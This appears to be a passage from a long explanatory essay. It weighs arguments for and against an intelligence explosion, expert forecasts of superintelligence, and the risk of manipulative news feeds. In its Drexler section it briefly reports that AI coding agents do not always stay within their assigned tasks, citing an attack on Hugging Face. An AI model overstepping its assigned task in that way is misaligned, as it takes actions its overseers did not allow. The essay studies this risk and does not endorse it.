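Chollet also claimed that general intelligence does not exist, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem as proof. Under this theorem, no algorithm does better than random guessing when performance is averaged over every possible problem.

For example, three coin flips can come out in eight ways, from HHH to TTT. If the first two flips are heads, only HHH and HHT remain. If we assume all eight sequences are equally likely, then heads and tails are equally likely on the third flip, and no method of prediction can beat a guess. Under the same assumption, this is true even after a thousand heads in a row.

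Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky explained the problem with Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for predicting a coin whose bias is unknown. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this probability that the next flip will be heads:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. The same rule will end up predicting about 73% for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and about 7% for one that lands heads 7% of the time, without any information about which coin is being flipped.

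Averaged over all possible sequences, Laplace's rule does no better than guessing, as the theorem requires. But most of those sequences contain nothing to learn. About 96% of all possible sequences of 100 flips have between 40 and 60 heads, so the sequences typical of a strongly biased coin barely affect the average. The real world has many regularities, and a method that can learn them will beat guessing on the problems people have.

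Some methods can also learn more kinds of regularity than others. If a coin alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule keeps predicting close to 50%, while a person soon sees the pattern. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, which is more general than a program that always predicts 73%. The theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than a person. Chollet's own ARC puzzles, published two years later, make sense only if some systems are better than others at learning unfamiliar tasks.

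None of this shows that a very general learner would be easy to build or quick to improve. Yudkowsky was refuting the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and he said in his reply for MIRI that he was not trying to make the whole case for one.

### Civilisation as the bottleneck

Chollet thought that human civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI over a very long time, and that no single AI could then design a better one, just as no single person can. He wrote that human brains had never been "a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

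Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, with computers to work on but no new experiments in physics or biology. Progress might be only 50 times faster, he wrote, but it would surely be faster. He also noted that Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, so adding more brains does not always help much.

The chess game is weak evidence, since Kasparov had himself learned from centuries of other people's games. The thought experiment is better, but the result depends on how much of AI research consists of thinking. If a share p of the work becomes 1,000 times faster and the rest does not speed up at all, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

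1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/1,000)

Yudkowsky's factor of 50 requires p, the share of the work that speeds up, to be about 98%. If researchers spend 10% of their time waiting for experiments to finish or chips to arrive, the factor is just under 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It supports Chollet's point that the slowest part of a process can determine its pace, though he was wrong to dismiss the speed of thought.

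Chollet's last argument was that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. For example, better robots help make better robots, and richer investors have more to invest. He claimed that such systems run into bottlenecks and grow linearly, or level off in an S-shaped curve. He thought science, perhaps the closest comparison, had advanced no faster in the second half of the 20th century than in the first.

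Yudkowsky answered that a graph of world GDP refutes this. Barak thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists use their results to obtain more results. Quantum physics, for example, helped engineers build computers, which now help physicists. Yudkowsky agreed with Chollet that science had recently progressed at a fairly steady pace, but blamed that pace on human bureaucracies.

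Chollet was wrong to say that no complex system grows exponentially, but exponential growth can be slow. An economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. His evidence from physics also has no natural unit of measurement, as in the chess example. The strongest version of his point is that the number of scientists rose greatly during the 20th century, so even steady progress would mean that each scientist was achieving less.

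Aaronson's assessment of Chollet's essay still seems right. He found valuable criticisms in it but, despite its title, nothing close to a proof of impossibility. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the other side.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists often describe self-improvement with the equation

dI/dt = kI^r

Here, I is the machine's ability on some scale, dI/dt is how fast it is improving, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent r shows how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. When r is 1, a machine that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. When r is less than 1, it improves less than twice as fast, because further improvements are harder to find. The table shows what happens if k and the starting ability are both 1.

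| r | Ability at time t | At t = 1 | At t = 1.9 | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.72 | 6.7 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 1 ÷ (1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |

When r is 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many occur before t = 2, when I becomes infinite. Nobody expects that to happen literally, since some limit would stop the growth first. But the model shows why people who agree about the feedback loop can disagree so much about its results. Early data may not settle the matter, because the three machines are still fairly close together at t = 1.

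The equation assumes that each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, a new model takes months to train and test. If r is still 1.5 but improvements arrive only at the end of each unit of time, ability goes from 1 to 2, 4.8, 15 and 76, which is extremely fast but never infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves more generally that ability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed for each round shrinks towards zero. Some rounds, such as developing a new way to manufacture chips, can take decades, and it seems unlikely that machines could shorten all of them indefinitely.

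According to the same paper, growth is more likely to speed up while machines take over from human researchers, continue for a time at a much higher exponential rate, and then level off. That could still be dangerous. Even if AI research only became ten times faster and didn't accelerate further, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued in detail for expecting diminishing returns. He granted for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, and questioned only whether it would then rapidly surpass it. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thought that claims of such rapid growth needed extraordinary evidence.

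He compared research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving at the old pace only because companies put vastly more money and labour into them. Machines might do research faster than people, but they too would run out of easy discoveries.

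The semiconductor example also supports the argument that AI could rapidly improve itself. Chips improved exponentially for more than 40 years while ideas became harder to find, because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. In AI research, better AI could supply the extra effort. Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out acceleration, but acceleration requires research effort to grow faster than the problems get harder.

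Thorstad also pointed to bottlenecks and physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars. Finally, he argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponential growth in computation had brought only linear gains.

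However, the gains in chess and Go are linear when measured in Elo points, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. These results are therefore weaker evidence of diminishing returns than they appear, and they show how much the conclusion depends on the scale used to measure skill.

Thorstad was more convincing when he answered the arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a small difference in ability can have enormous effects, citing Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this was a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It gives no reason to think that large returns would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Bostrom listed more specific ways to improve an AI, such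 as training it on a larger library. Thorstad accepted several of them as plausible but denied that they would sustain rapid growth for long enough.

His argument is strongest against predictions of growth over many orders of magnitude. He acknowledged that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A short burst of progress would not meet Good's definition of an explosion, but it might still be too fast for companies and governments to manage.

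### Automated research without a self-improving machine

Good and Bostrom mostly imagined a single machine that improved itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that rapid progress did not require such a machine. He assumed that AI could eventually automate any human task, including the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing training methods, searching for better networks and testing finished systems. Separate systems could automate these one by one. AI technology as a whole would then help to improve itself, although no individual system rewrote its own program.

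Drexler cited programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected AI research to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought even partial automation could speed up progress considerably. He argued that the belief that an intelligence explosion required a self-improving agent encouraged complacency, and cited Chollet and Kelly as examples. If he was right, AI progress could speed up considerably even if Chollet was correct that no AI could design a better one by itself.

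Drexler also thought this route would be easier to control. A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of the world, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given. It would have no long-term goal and no reason to resist shutdown. People could provide almost any service by combining systems with limited tasks, so there would be little to gain from building the kind of agent that worried Russell. He did not claim this made AI safe, since people could misuse such services or use them to build dangerous agents anyway.

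Drexler's account describes the research of 2026 better than Good's does. AI companies use many AI systems for parts of the work, while people decide what to work on and review the results. Drexler predicted less accurately which systems would do this work. He emphasised specialised services with limited tasks, but companies now rely on coding agents that are built from general-purpose models and plan long sequences of actions. These agents do not always stay within their assigned tasks, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

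### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's engineers first used chatbots for short pieces of code and later used agents that could write and edit entire files. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Anthropic's report that Claude writes 80% of its code is good evidence that machines can do a large part of the work, but it does not mean that research is going five times as fast. If writing code had taken 40% of the effort and now took none, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people could not review the new code as fast as Claude produced it, and that Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law.

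Anthropic described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress might stall, AI might keep making research more efficient while people directed the work, or AI might take over its own development entirely. Anthropic thought a stall unlikely because it saw no sign of one, and placed itself on the second path. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential curve, so the absence of a slowdown is weak evidence about when one will come.

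Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from OpenAI's September report that shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that OpenAI's researchers found AI worth using, but spending doesn't measure what their research achieved, and it can also rise because a new model is more expensive.

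METR tested research ability more directly, with a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of about 4% a step. METR estimated that each 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times, with up to $10,000 each to spend on computation, but they made only small contributions.

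This was a demanding test, because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises a program to a robot that helps pick apples, and cites several researchers who think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. An agent that can find only the easy improvements can save people a lot of time, but it can't keep improving a program after they stop.

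In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress in AI could keep accelerating with no increase in staff or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They try to measure this whole loop, describing each link by the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

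Suppose making algorithms 1% more efficient raises AI's capabilities by 0.5%, and each 1% rise in capabilities makes further discoveries 0.8% faster. Multiplying the two gives the strength of this loop, 0.4. Better algorithms may also make discoveries easier or harder in other ways. If that adds 0.3, the total is 0.7. The total has the same role as r in the growth equation, so at 0.7 progress would gradually slow. If AI became twice as useful for research, the loop's strength would double to 0.8, the total would rise to 1.1, and progress would accelerate by itself.

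For their estimate, Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch index. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimated that each point had added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15%. The feedback loop was therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration, but they found ample evidence that it had been getting stronger.

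Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), called the estimate "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies have not published much of the data the estimate needs, such as how much computing power they use to run AI researchers. It is also unclear how far better researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If each new idea needs a large experiment, even very capable automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for computing power.

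They also distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from those useful in the wider economy. Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions is relevant because AI might improve much faster at work that computers can check, such as programming, than at other work. An acceleration might at first affect only AI companies, and people outside them could find it hard to tell how fast AI was improving.

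## Expert forecasts and when to start preparing

Nobody in the late 2010s could calculate when superintelligence would arrive, so people on both sides cited surveys of AI researchers. The surveys are fairly good evidence of what the field believed, but a poor guide to when anything will happen, because the answers changed by decades depending on how the question was worded.

### Bostrom's survey and Etzioni's

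*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a short questionnaire given to four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, 31% replied, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The respondents expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years.

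People who go to a conference on AGI probably take its prospects more seriously than most researchers do. The most-cited group is a better guide to the field, but only 29 of its 100 members replied. (Even their median is in some doubt. Slate Star Codex gives it as 2050. AI Impacts gives 2040, but its three dates for this group are identical to those for all four groups combined, which looks like a copying error.)

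Etzioni objected that Bostrom's main source of data on timing was the opinions of AI researchers, but he also surveyed researchers himself. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his question to 193 of its fellows, who had been honoured for significant work, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts reports that 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, and the other 92.5% chose "more than 25 years" or "never".

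The poll was good evidence for part of Etzioni's argument. Experienced researchers, answering anonymously, almost all thought that superintelligence was more than a generation away, and a newspaper reader in 2016 could easily have believed otherwise. MIT Technology Review later added his response to the article in which Dafoe and Russell criticised the poll. He wrote that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and that his article had offered some. He was pleased they agreed with him that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that they differed on many other details and that "time will tell", but he did not answer their main complaint, that his question never mentioned danger.

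Dafoe and Russell also argued, correctly, that the poll agreed with Bostrom's data. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought human-level AI would take more than 25 years to become 50% likely, so they would presumably have given a later date for superintelligence. But Dafoe and Russell went too far when they suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable." Someone who expected superintelligence in 2500, and wasn't very sure of it, would also have chosen "more than 25 years".

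The evidence about danger came from the most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity or catastrophic. This was the right question to ask, but only 29 of these researchers replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people.

A date more than 25 years away has some bearing on how much to worry. It gives people more time to find a solution, but it also makes the eventual machine more likely to be unlike anything they can study now. It doesn't show how much harm the machine would do, or whether 25 years is long enough to prevent it. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni's reasoning would also have justified ignoring climate change. The comparison supports preparing early for a distant harm, but climate scientists had measured a warming trend and had a well-tested explanation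 of its cause, while people worried about superintelligence had no evidence as strong.

### Two wordings, 75 years apart

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of a larger survey, also run in 2016, that asked about both timing and danger. According to Slate Star Codex, the survey went to 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences, and 352 replied. The blog's author discloses that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend.

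Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others first estimated when machines could take over particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then when machines could do the same for every occupation. The date for all occupations was 75 years later than the date for all tasks. It should be no later, because jobs are made of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could do every job.

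Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached 50%. (Early reports of the 2016 survey gave 2062 and 2139.)

| Year of survey | Replies | All tasks | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Thinking about particular jobs may also remind people how much those jobs involve. Slate Star Codex pointed out that the 2016 respondents put AI research last among the listed occupations, 80 years away. It suggested that they knew in detail how hard their own work was to automate, while a job like writing bestsellers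 looked simple from outside. But the respondents also expected the automation of all jobs to come about 40 years after the automation of AI research, and they did not indicate which job would take that long.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2023, some respondents gave the probability that machines could do every task by specified years, and their forecasts reached 50% after 34 years. Others gave the years by which the probability would reach specified levels, and their forecasts reached 50% after 17 years. You could therefore quote 2040, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey as the date for much the same event.

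Changes over time are easier to interpret, since the wording stayed nearly the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers questioned some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their forecast for all tasks had moved from 2062 to 2076. In 2022 the forecast in the full survey was 2060, close to the 2016 date. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that people from the old and new ones had similar opinions. Most researchers seem not to have foreseen the progress of language models and to have changed their forecasts after seeing it.

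### What researchers thought about the danger

The 2016 survey also presented Russell's argument about misspecified objectives and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Slate Star Codex reports that 70% called the problem at least moderately important, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field, and 63% rated working on it now as less valuable than working on other problems. The majority view was closer to Russell's on the danger and to Etzioni's on the timing. Yet 47% thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did, and only 11% thought it should give less.

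The researchers surveyed in 2016 were divided about an intelligence explosion, and here too the wording had a large effect. Half of them put the chance that the argument for one was broadly correct at 40% or less, and 29% put it above 60%. When they were instead asked how likely machines were to become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, the median answer was only 10%. Grace and colleagues found the same median in 2022 and 2023. For a 30-year period, the median rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in the later surveys.

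In 2016, the respondents gave about a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. By 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad, depending on the question. These figures refute the claim that only people outside the field worried about superintelligence. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real, because someone who builds image classifiers has no special knowledge of how a superintelligent machine would behave.

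### How the forecasts have turned out

The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2026. That has not happened, but they already thought it unlikely, so their forecasts for smaller milestones are a better test of their accuracy.

Respondents expected machines to beat people at poker by about 2020. That was slightly too late, as Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University announced in July 2019 that their program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals in six-player games. Respondents expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could write passable ones in 2022. They put original, high-level mathematical research nearly 50 years away. AI systems had produced some original proofs by 2026, decades ahead of that forecast, although research also includes choosing which questions are worth asking.

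The forecast date for Angry Birds, a game in which players use a slingshot to knock down structures, was 2019, and no program was widely known to beat the best players by then. This forecast is harder to call wrong, because the surveys counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year. No large laboratory seems to have made Angry Birds a priority, so the lack of a known success doesn't show that the forecast was too early. It is easier to show that a forecast was too late, because one success before the forecast date is enough.

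Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across their surveys and found that forecasts for 15 of them had moved later since 2016. This is not good evidence that AI progressed more slowly than researchers expected, because the survey asked how many more years a task would take even if machines could already do it. Someone who had expected poker to take until 2020 could hardly give an earlier date in 2023. The milestones that mattered most to the dispute, in language and mathematics, mostly came earlier than expected.

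### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks took more responsibility for his forecasts than anyone else in the dispute. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robots and space travel, nearly all with dates, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been "a little too optimistic".

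Brooks did very well at predicting the progress of physical machines. In 2018, he wrote that before 2028 no company would deploy a robot that could carry a package from a van into a house, and no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared both predictions correct in July, 18 months before the deadline, because he had not seen even a convincing demonstration. He also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, which some readers had thought absurdly pessimistic. In 2025 the share was below 8.5%. His clearest failure was also too optimistic, a prediction that space-tourism companies would be flying customers more than once a week by 2026.

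Brooks's record on driverless taxis is more mixed. He predicted that they would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, and Waymo, the leading company, had reached only five major cities in 2025. In judging this prediction, he counted Waymo's cars as driverless, although people at a control centre sometimes give them instructions. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off, even within a limited part of one city, before 2032. Waymo has arguably offered this for some time, so if its cars count as driverless, that prediction was too pessimistic.

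Brooks's most important success also depends on a generous reading. In 2018, he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. He counts large language models, which became famous in 2023 and use a design from 2017, as fulfilling this prediction. The dates fit well, but language models are an example of deep learning. Brooks admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

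"No earlier than" predictions are also fairly safe, since they are correct if the event never happens. Still, companies were promising many of these products within a few years, and Brooks was right to doubt them. His record is weaker in areas where machines needed no body. The predictions most closely related to general intelligence are still open, including his prediction that no robot will seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048.

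### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts whose median forecast still puts AGI decades away. This gives the sceptics of 2016 some support, but forecasts moved so far in the year after ChatGPT's release that a distant median should offer little reassurance.

A median also doesn't show how likely a much earlier arrival is, which matters more for deciding how soon to prepare. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast put the chance of machines that could do every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

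### How long preparation takes

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars relies on the idea that people can deal with a distant problem later. Russell answered that the right time to start depends both on when the problem will occur and on how long a solution will take. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how much time they needed.

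Russell also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. No one is trying to send billions of people to Mars, but companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He compared this effort to moving the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they got there.

The asteroid analogy illustrates his point about lead times clearly, but it leaves out most of what people disagreed about. AI researchers could not calculate when superintelligence might arrive or how much harm it might do, as astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and the damage it would cause. His argument about lead times still holds when the date is uncertain.

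Suppose preparation takes 15 years, and superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 25% chance of arriving within 25. If people start preparing now, there is a 10% chance that it will arrive before they are ready. If they wait ten years, they won't be ready for 25 years, and the chance rises to 25%. Waiting is much riskier in this example, even though superintelligence will probably take more than 25 years, as Etzioni's respondents thought.

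How much the extra 15 percentage points matter depends on what happens if superintelligence arrives before people are ready. If one such arrival in ten led to catastrophe, the delay would add 1.5 percentage points to the risk. That is a large increase in a danger to everyone alive, and avoiding it would have required only a small number of researchers to change what they worked on in 2016.

Etzioni rejected reasoning of this kind in 2020, comparing it to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. He argued that an equally improbable god might punish Christians instead, so an argument from infinite penalties can justify anything. *Response to Oren Etzioni's How to know if artificial intelligence*, a LessWrong post that reproduces his article with comments, replies that the probabilities are not tiny, and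 that people fasten seat belts and insure their houses against less likely events.

The 2016 survey supports that reply. Its respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2026, and about a 5% chance that such machines would have an extremely bad effect in the long run. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%, or one in 200. This is only a rough calculation, but a one-in-200 risk of extinction justifies some precautions even without assuming that extinction is infinitely bad. Etzioni's objection is a good one against people who would recommend the same precautions however small the probability.

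### Waiting for a warning

Preparation could safely wait if people would get a clear warning while there was still enough time to prepare. Brooks expected many such warnings. In MIT Technology Review, he criticized pessimists for imagining superintelligence appearing in a world otherwise like the present one. He wrote that less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before evil superintelligences, and "really grumpy" ones would come before those. People would change both the machines and the environment around them along the way. He accepted that there might be challenges, but denied that they would be sudden.

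Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that no signal would be clear enough to prompt people to prepare for AGI. He described a 1960s experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors beside them ignored it. A fire alarm is useful because everyone hears it and nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thought no event would do the same for AGI. Researchers would find a way to play down each advance, and many would still be calling AGI distant shortly before it arrived.

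Etzioni's 2020 article proposed four warning signs, which he called "canaries" after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. One was a program that could formulate its own learning problems, as a person does when they decide to learn to drive and notice that their parking needs more practice. The others were a self-driving car as good as a human driver; an AI doctor that could do the whole job, including interviewing patients and consulting colleagues; and an assistant like Amazon's Alexa that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When he told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, Alexa replied that it didn't know.

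AI passed the conversational canary test within three years, when ChatGPT could discuss almost any subject and easily answer questions about trophies. It has partly passed the others. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver but still need occasional human help. Chatbots can take a medical history and suggest a diagnosis, though they cannot do everything a doctor does. AI agents run experiments and train other models, but people still choose most of the goals. Yudkowsky expected people to argue about partial successes like these.

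Etzioni believed that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. The LessWrong post calls this inconsistent, since he had chosen the canaries as signs that human-level AI was no longer far away. It also compares his advice to cutting the budget for pandemic prevention until a new disease starts spreading. The criticism is fair, because he didn't estimate how long the precautions would take or how much time would remain after a canary collapsed.

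On the other hand, Yudkowsky underestimated how much one event could change opinion. Grace and colleagues point out that in the year after ChatGPT's release, many people signed two open letters on AI safety, and governments around the world took their first steps towards regulation. Researchers also brought their forecasts forward by 13 years. But ChatGPT's release did not produce agreement that AGI was close, or on what to do about it.

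Brooks was right that people would first gain experience from weaker systems, as they did from the attack on Hugging Face. But people who wait for such a warning before starting work have less time to finish it.

### Work that may be wasted

Uncertainty about how AGI will work is a better reason for delay than the hope of a warning. Brooks wrote in MIT Technology Review that the properties of AGI were "completely unknown". If so, researchers may spend years on safeguards for a design that no one ever builds, just as someone working on the safety of air travel in 1800 might have written rules for balloons rather than airplanes.

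The earlier example can include this possibility if the chance of arrival is assumed to rise evenly from 10% by year 15 to 25% by year 25. If half of the work in the first ten years turns out to be useless, people who start now will be ready after 20 years instead of 15, and their chance of being unready will be 17.5%. That is higher than 10% but lower than the 25% they would face by waiting. If all the early work is useless, they will be no better prepared than the people who waited, and will have wasted ten years of work.

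Waiting may also make the job easier, because researchers will know more about the technology. In the example, though, ten years of waiting would have to cut preparation time from 15 years to five for the two plans to be equally safe. Even then, people who had started early could use the same discoveries. Waiting would save money and talent, but it would reduce the risk only if early work would have committed everyone to bad ideas.

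Early research on AI safety had mixed results. Training on people's ratings, which helped make chatbots useful, grew out of work in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. That work used existing deep learning and reinforcement learning, and did not require anyone to know what AGI would look like. But in 2020, MIRI announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. These results suggest that the objection that early work is wasted applies much more strongly to theories about machines nobody can build yet than to experiments on existing systems.

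## Manipulation by systems that choose what people see

Chollet doubted that AI could improve itself explosively, but he thought that the AI of 2018 could already do serious political harm. That March, *The Guardian* and other news outlets reported that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm linked to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had misused data on about 50 million Facebook users. Chollet, who worked for Google, responded with tweets and then an essay, *What worries me about AI*. He worried less about the loss of privacy than about Facebook's News Feed, the program that chooses which posts each user sees. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that political control through such a program would not require "self-aware, superintelligent AI".

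His argument therefore requires only that a program can learn what influences people and that people are easy to influence, so it doesn't depend on most of the questions about general intelligence. Evidence on how easily people change their minds existed in 2018, and there is much more now.

### A loop with a person in it

A social network can observe its users through their likes, messages and status updates, and it chooses what they see. Chollet argued that a system with both abilities can repeatedly estimate what a user thinks or feels, select posts to show her, measure her response, and adjust the next selection to get closer to its goal. This is reinforcement learning with a person in place of an Atari game. He compared the weaknesses of the human mind to security flaws that nobody can repair, and argued that algorithms would get better at exploiting them.

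Chollet described five ways a feed could change someone's opinion. To turn a user against a new tax, it could present her with criticism of the tax mostly alongside things she identifies with, such as her religion or her home town. It could show posts she wrote in support of the tax only to people likely to attack them, and posts she wrote against it only to people (or bots) that would "like" them. It could favour posts from friends who opposed the tax, so that she overestimated how many people opposed it. It could also find out which articles had changed the minds of people with similar personalities, and show her those. He thought algorithms might eventually write such material from scratch for a single reader.

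He did not think every recommendation system was dangerous. He listed four conditions and thought that a serious threat required most of them:

- The product both observes people's states of mind and controls what they see.
- It is a major source of information, and typical users spend several hours a day on it.
- It has a social side, so that it can use other people's approval and disapproval.
- The company profits from manipulating users and keeping them on the product longer.

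Amazon's product recommendations fail the second condition because they are too small a part of anyone's life. Chollet also exempted search engines, since users could easily switch to a competitor if the results stopped being useful. That conclusion favored his employer, Google. Filippo Menczer, who studied misinformation at Indiana University, told Nautilus that search engines also try to predict what people will find engaging, and that ranking by popularity can spread false stories.

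The conditions are sensible, but meeting them shows only that a company has the means and a motive to manipulate people. In a tweet that Nautilus quotes, Chollet went much further, writing that a company choosing someone's news for years is "in control of your political beliefs and your worldview". Whether this is true depends on how much people's beliefs change in response to what they see.

### Large experiments, small effects

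Facebook had already run an experiment on its users' emotions. For a week in January 2012, it altered the feeds of 689,003 people, as Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The program left out a share of the posts with positive words for some people and a share of the posts with negative words for others. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

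When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words they used fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Removing negative posts had the opposite effects, of about the same size. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, about a tenth of what psychologists usually call a small effect.

The study is good evidence that a feed can influence what people write, because Facebook assigned people at random and the sample was very large. But the researchers counted words and did not measure moods, so it is weak evidence that a feed can control how people feel. Someone whose friends sound gloomy may just think it tactless to post a cheerful message. The study also lasted only a week, while Chollet had years in mind.

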